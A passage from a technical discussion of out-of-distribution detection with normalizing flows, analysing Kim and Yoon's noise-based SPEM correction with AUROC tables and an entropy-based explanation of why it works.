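A restriction would have helped here. A flow consisting of one linear layer can represent any Gaussian exactly, and with enough training data it would give nearly correct densities far from the training points too. But this works because the restriction is true of the data. The same linear flow would fit photographs badly, and nothing guarantees that its errors would put house numbers below them. (This is an elementary observation, not a result from the thesis.)

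### Correcting the ranking with noise

Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), adds noise to each test image before the flow scores it, and adds more noise to images that look less familiar. It changes neither the architecture nor the training.

1. A ResNet-152, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, turns every training image into a feature vector, and the method stores these vectors.
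2. For a test image, the method finds the largest cosine similarity λ between its features and the stored ones. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)·α to the pixels, where α sets the overall strength.
4. The flow's likelihood for the noisy image is the score.

A second version gives the flow only the noise. The table shows the AUROC (%) for Glow, with α = 0.3 for noisy images and 0.1 for noise alone. The last column uses the similarity λ directly, without a flow.

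| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | Noisy image | Noise alone | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8.1 | 97.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 9.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.3 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 12.9 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 51.4 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 73.6 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

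Residual Flow gave similar results, with its score rising from 2.6 to 99.2 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The similarity alone did at least as well as the full method with Residual Flow on nine of the ten dataset pairs, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that the full method outperforms it.

The entropy limit from earlier in this section explains why the noise works. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on pixels from 0 to 1, has an entropy of about 3.40 bits per value, and an image with that noise added cannot have less. At 0.0104 the figure reaches 3.464, the score of the original Glow on CIFAR-10. Beyond that point no density model of any architecture could give noisy house numbers a better average score than that Glow gives photographs. In Kim and Yoon's earlier test, which added noise only to SVHN, the AUROC approached 100 at about the same level. (The calculation does not come from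 the paper.)

The version with noise alone works in the same way. An image with λ = 0.9 gets noise of standard deviation 0.01, and one with λ = 0.6 gets 0.04. The wider noise has 2 more bits of entropy per value, or 6,144 per image, so a flow will normally give the second image a much lower likelihood. The pretrained classifier determines which images are unfamiliar, and the flow only converts the similarity into a likelihood, which is why the last two columns nearly agree.

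Kim and Yoon tried to show that the flow contributes to detection when the similarity is poor. They replaced λ with random numbers that separated the two datasets only moderately, with an AUROC of about 76. For a Residual Flow trained on SVHN, the method then reached AUROCs of 81.6 against CIFAR-10 and 78.5 against CelebA, so the flow did contribute. But the unaltered likelihood already had an AUROC above 99 on these pairs, so badly chosen noise had removed most of the flow's ability to separate them.

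SPEM therefore does not refute explanations based on architecture. The correction works on both a coupling flow and a residual flow because it changes the inputs in a way that would affect any density model, and it does not explain why the original ranking was wrong. It does confirm that likelihood depends heavily on how predictable the pixel values are, which fits both the entropy account and the finding that coupling layers predict pixels from their neighbours.

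Kim and Yoon's assumptions about entropy did not fully explain one of their own tests. They scored pure noise of increasing strength with Glows trained on different datasets. The CelebA model began to reject the noise at nearly the same low strength as the SVHN model, while the CIFAR-10 model needed stronger noise. Kim and Yoon had expected CelebA to behave like CIFAR-10, because they take the two to have similar entropy. CelebA's portraits may have lower entropy than they assume. If not, the difference must come from the model's divergence from the unfamiliar data, which is the term through which an architecture could improve the ranking.
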